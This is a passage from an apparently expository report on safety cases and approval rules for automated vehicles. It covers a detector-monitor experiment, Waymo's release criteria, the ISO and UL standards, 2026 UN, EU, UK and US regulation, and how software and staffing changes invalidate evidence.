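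The team trained the monitor on a public detector's results for 6,127 road images. It found ten groups, and in two of them the detector was unreliable. One was a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night. The team wrote an ODD that excluded both groups, then built an example assurance case (a more general term for a safety case) for a single hazard, a stopped car ahead that the detector misses:

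| Step | Value per frame |
|---|---|
| Chance of missing a stopped car | 0.23 |
| Chance of meeting one, assuming one every 500 metres at 40 km/h | 0.0022 |
| Chance that a miss causes a crash, assumed to be the worst case | 1 |
| Rate of crashes from this hazard | 0.00051 |

At ten frames a second, that comes to about one crash every three minutes. The real rate would be far lower, because the car's tracker keeps an object's record through several missed frames, and the team calculates that a crash takes 14 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 770 million. But a car that is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next, so neither figure is believable. The case identifies how often misses come in long runs as the missing number, and leaves the acceptable crash rate for a safety expert to choose.

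The learned rules performed less well as a runtime monitor. The next table shows the team's results for hazardous misses, converted to counts per 10,000 frames.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Other frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 50 | 320 |

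The paper's abstract reports that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but on these figures it caught no hazardous misses. It rejected few frames because it seldom intervened. The team argues that little was left to catch once the ODD excluded the bad conditions, and the test did contain only about a dozen hazardous misses. The method looks more useful for deciding where a detector may operate than for monitoring it during operation.

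### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies. Its *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The criteria cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well in its intended use and location, keeps known risks low, and has monitoring that would catch new ones. An internal steering committee and an internal safety board review the results. The company then compares its predictions with crash data from the road.

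*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo set performance criteria before each new software version or ODD expansion, and delayed the release or expansion if the analysis revealed critical issues. One of Waymo's methods, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), runs a candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts and adds up the collisions and serious injuries.

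This is a sensible mixture of evidence, and Waymo is right that no single measure would be enough. But the company both sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. Whatever tests Waymo applied to its August 2025 software release did not catch the fault that caused its taxis to drive past school buses.

### What the standards ask

Car makers support their safety cases by following technical standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how three of these standards fit together.

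Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. For a life-threatening fault in a common situation, the level is B if a driver could easily control the car and D if control would be difficult or impossible. A company that removes the driver may therefore have to develop the same component, or the monitor that guards it, to a higher level.

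ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off motorway feature that mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers to take over the steering. Under ISO 26262 this hazard gets no integrity level, partly because the driver is responsible. Under ISO 21448 engineers still have to assess it, because it could cause severe injuries and the driver might not regain control. They must set a criterion for acceptable risk, for example no more risk than with a competent human driver, and turn it into measurable test targets.

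ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. Engineers must link each safety requirement to the data used for training and testing, monitor the system after release, and approve it again after any modification. For the motorway feature, Abbaspour and colleagues derive example requirements for a monitor that checks whether the car is inside its ODD:

- It calculates a confidence score at least five times a second.
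- If the score falls below 0.80, the system alerts the driver and begins to slow within 100 milliseconds.
- At least 99% of its answers are right, with no more than one wrong answer in ten hours.

The last requirement shows why such numbers need checking. At five answers a second, ten hours contain 180,000 answers, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong answers rather than one, unless the engineers count a long run of errors as a single error. The 0.80 threshold also needs evidence that the score is reliable.

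UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a company to argue in a safety case that the whole product is safe, including its maintenance and any people who support it. The company must also track indicators that would show when a claim in the case is no longer true. The standard does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

### Approval rules in 2026

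The United Nations' new rules for automated driving require a safety case. The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, in which each country decides how to put it into national law.

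The UN Regulation had still to enter into force after the June 2026 vote that UN News reported. The United Nations formally notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can enter into force is about 30 January 2027. In March 2027, the UN forum will consider whether to adopt guidance on how to interpret both texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

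Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must provide a safety case, have an audited safety management system, and report significant safety events after release. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on this evidence than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits systems that no fixed test could cover, but it depends heavily on the skill of the authority that reviews the safety case.

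The rules are less detailed on remote staff. The draft regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The proposal called for the next version to distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention. Until then, two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence about the same control room.

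The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles on predefined areas or routes, and automated valet parking. It treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job, which is largely a statistical claim. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, or ask it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h after an emergency stop, but may not drive it. The manufacturer must document its fallback strategy and the conditions that trigger a request to an operator, which are matters for the policy layer.

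According to Europalov, approvals limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that an amendment lifted the limit for automated valet parking from 24 March 2026. Parking is the first use the Commission has exempted, so the limit still restricts large robotaxi fleets.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The Act still needs secondary legislation and guidance, according to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, so companies do not yet know in detail what evidence they must submit.

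According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public about the draft UN template, including its requirement for a valid safety case, and whether the template would conflict with existing US standards. As a party to the agreement, the United States is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the template, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Until it adopts such a rule, federal regulations do not require companies to submit a safety case before deploying driverless cars, though states can set their own conditions.

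### When the software or the staff change

A safety case describes one version of the system, and driving software changes often. If a company releases a new version every six weeks and its fleet drives four million miles a week, each version covers 24 million miles. If none of those miles involves a fatal crash, they show only that the fatal crash rate is below 125 per billion miles, about 12 times the human rate. To use the miles from earlier versions, the company has to argue that the new version is no worse. Simulated tests on each release can support that argument only for the situations they contain.

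| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| New planner, same checker | Proof of the checker, range tests of its sensors | Monitor coverage, rate of rejected paths |
| New perception that feeds the checker | Proof of the checker's logic | Accuracy of distances, rate of missed objects |
| New rule or threshold in the policy layer | Tests of each fallback on its own | Check of all combinations, tests of switching between modes |
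| Fewer operators per vehicle | Accuracy at the old workload | Waiting times and accuracy at the new workload |
| Operators with different training | Tests of the connection and displays | Trials with the new staff |

A separate, simple checker has a practical advantage because its proof remains valid when the planner changes. However, the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed that its measured coverage does not remain valid. A software update can also make evidence about supervising drivers out of date if it makes errors rarer and drivers therefore pay less attention than they did in the trial.

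Changes in staffing are easier to overlook because they don't require a code release. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes separate safety cases for the manufacturer and the operator of a service, with data from the road to check the assumptions in both. Staffing fits naturally in the operator's case, but the manufacturer's case may also assume that someone answers within 30 seconds, so a change in one case has to trigger a review of the other. If 70 agents are busy 45% of the time and the company keeps only 35, each will be busy 90% of the time. An ordinary surge in requests will then create a queue, and the old records of waiting times will no longer apply.

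Uber made a staffing change of this kind before the Tempe crash, when it removed the second employee from its test cars. Anything the company had learned about supervision with two people in the car was no longer good evidence about supervision with one.
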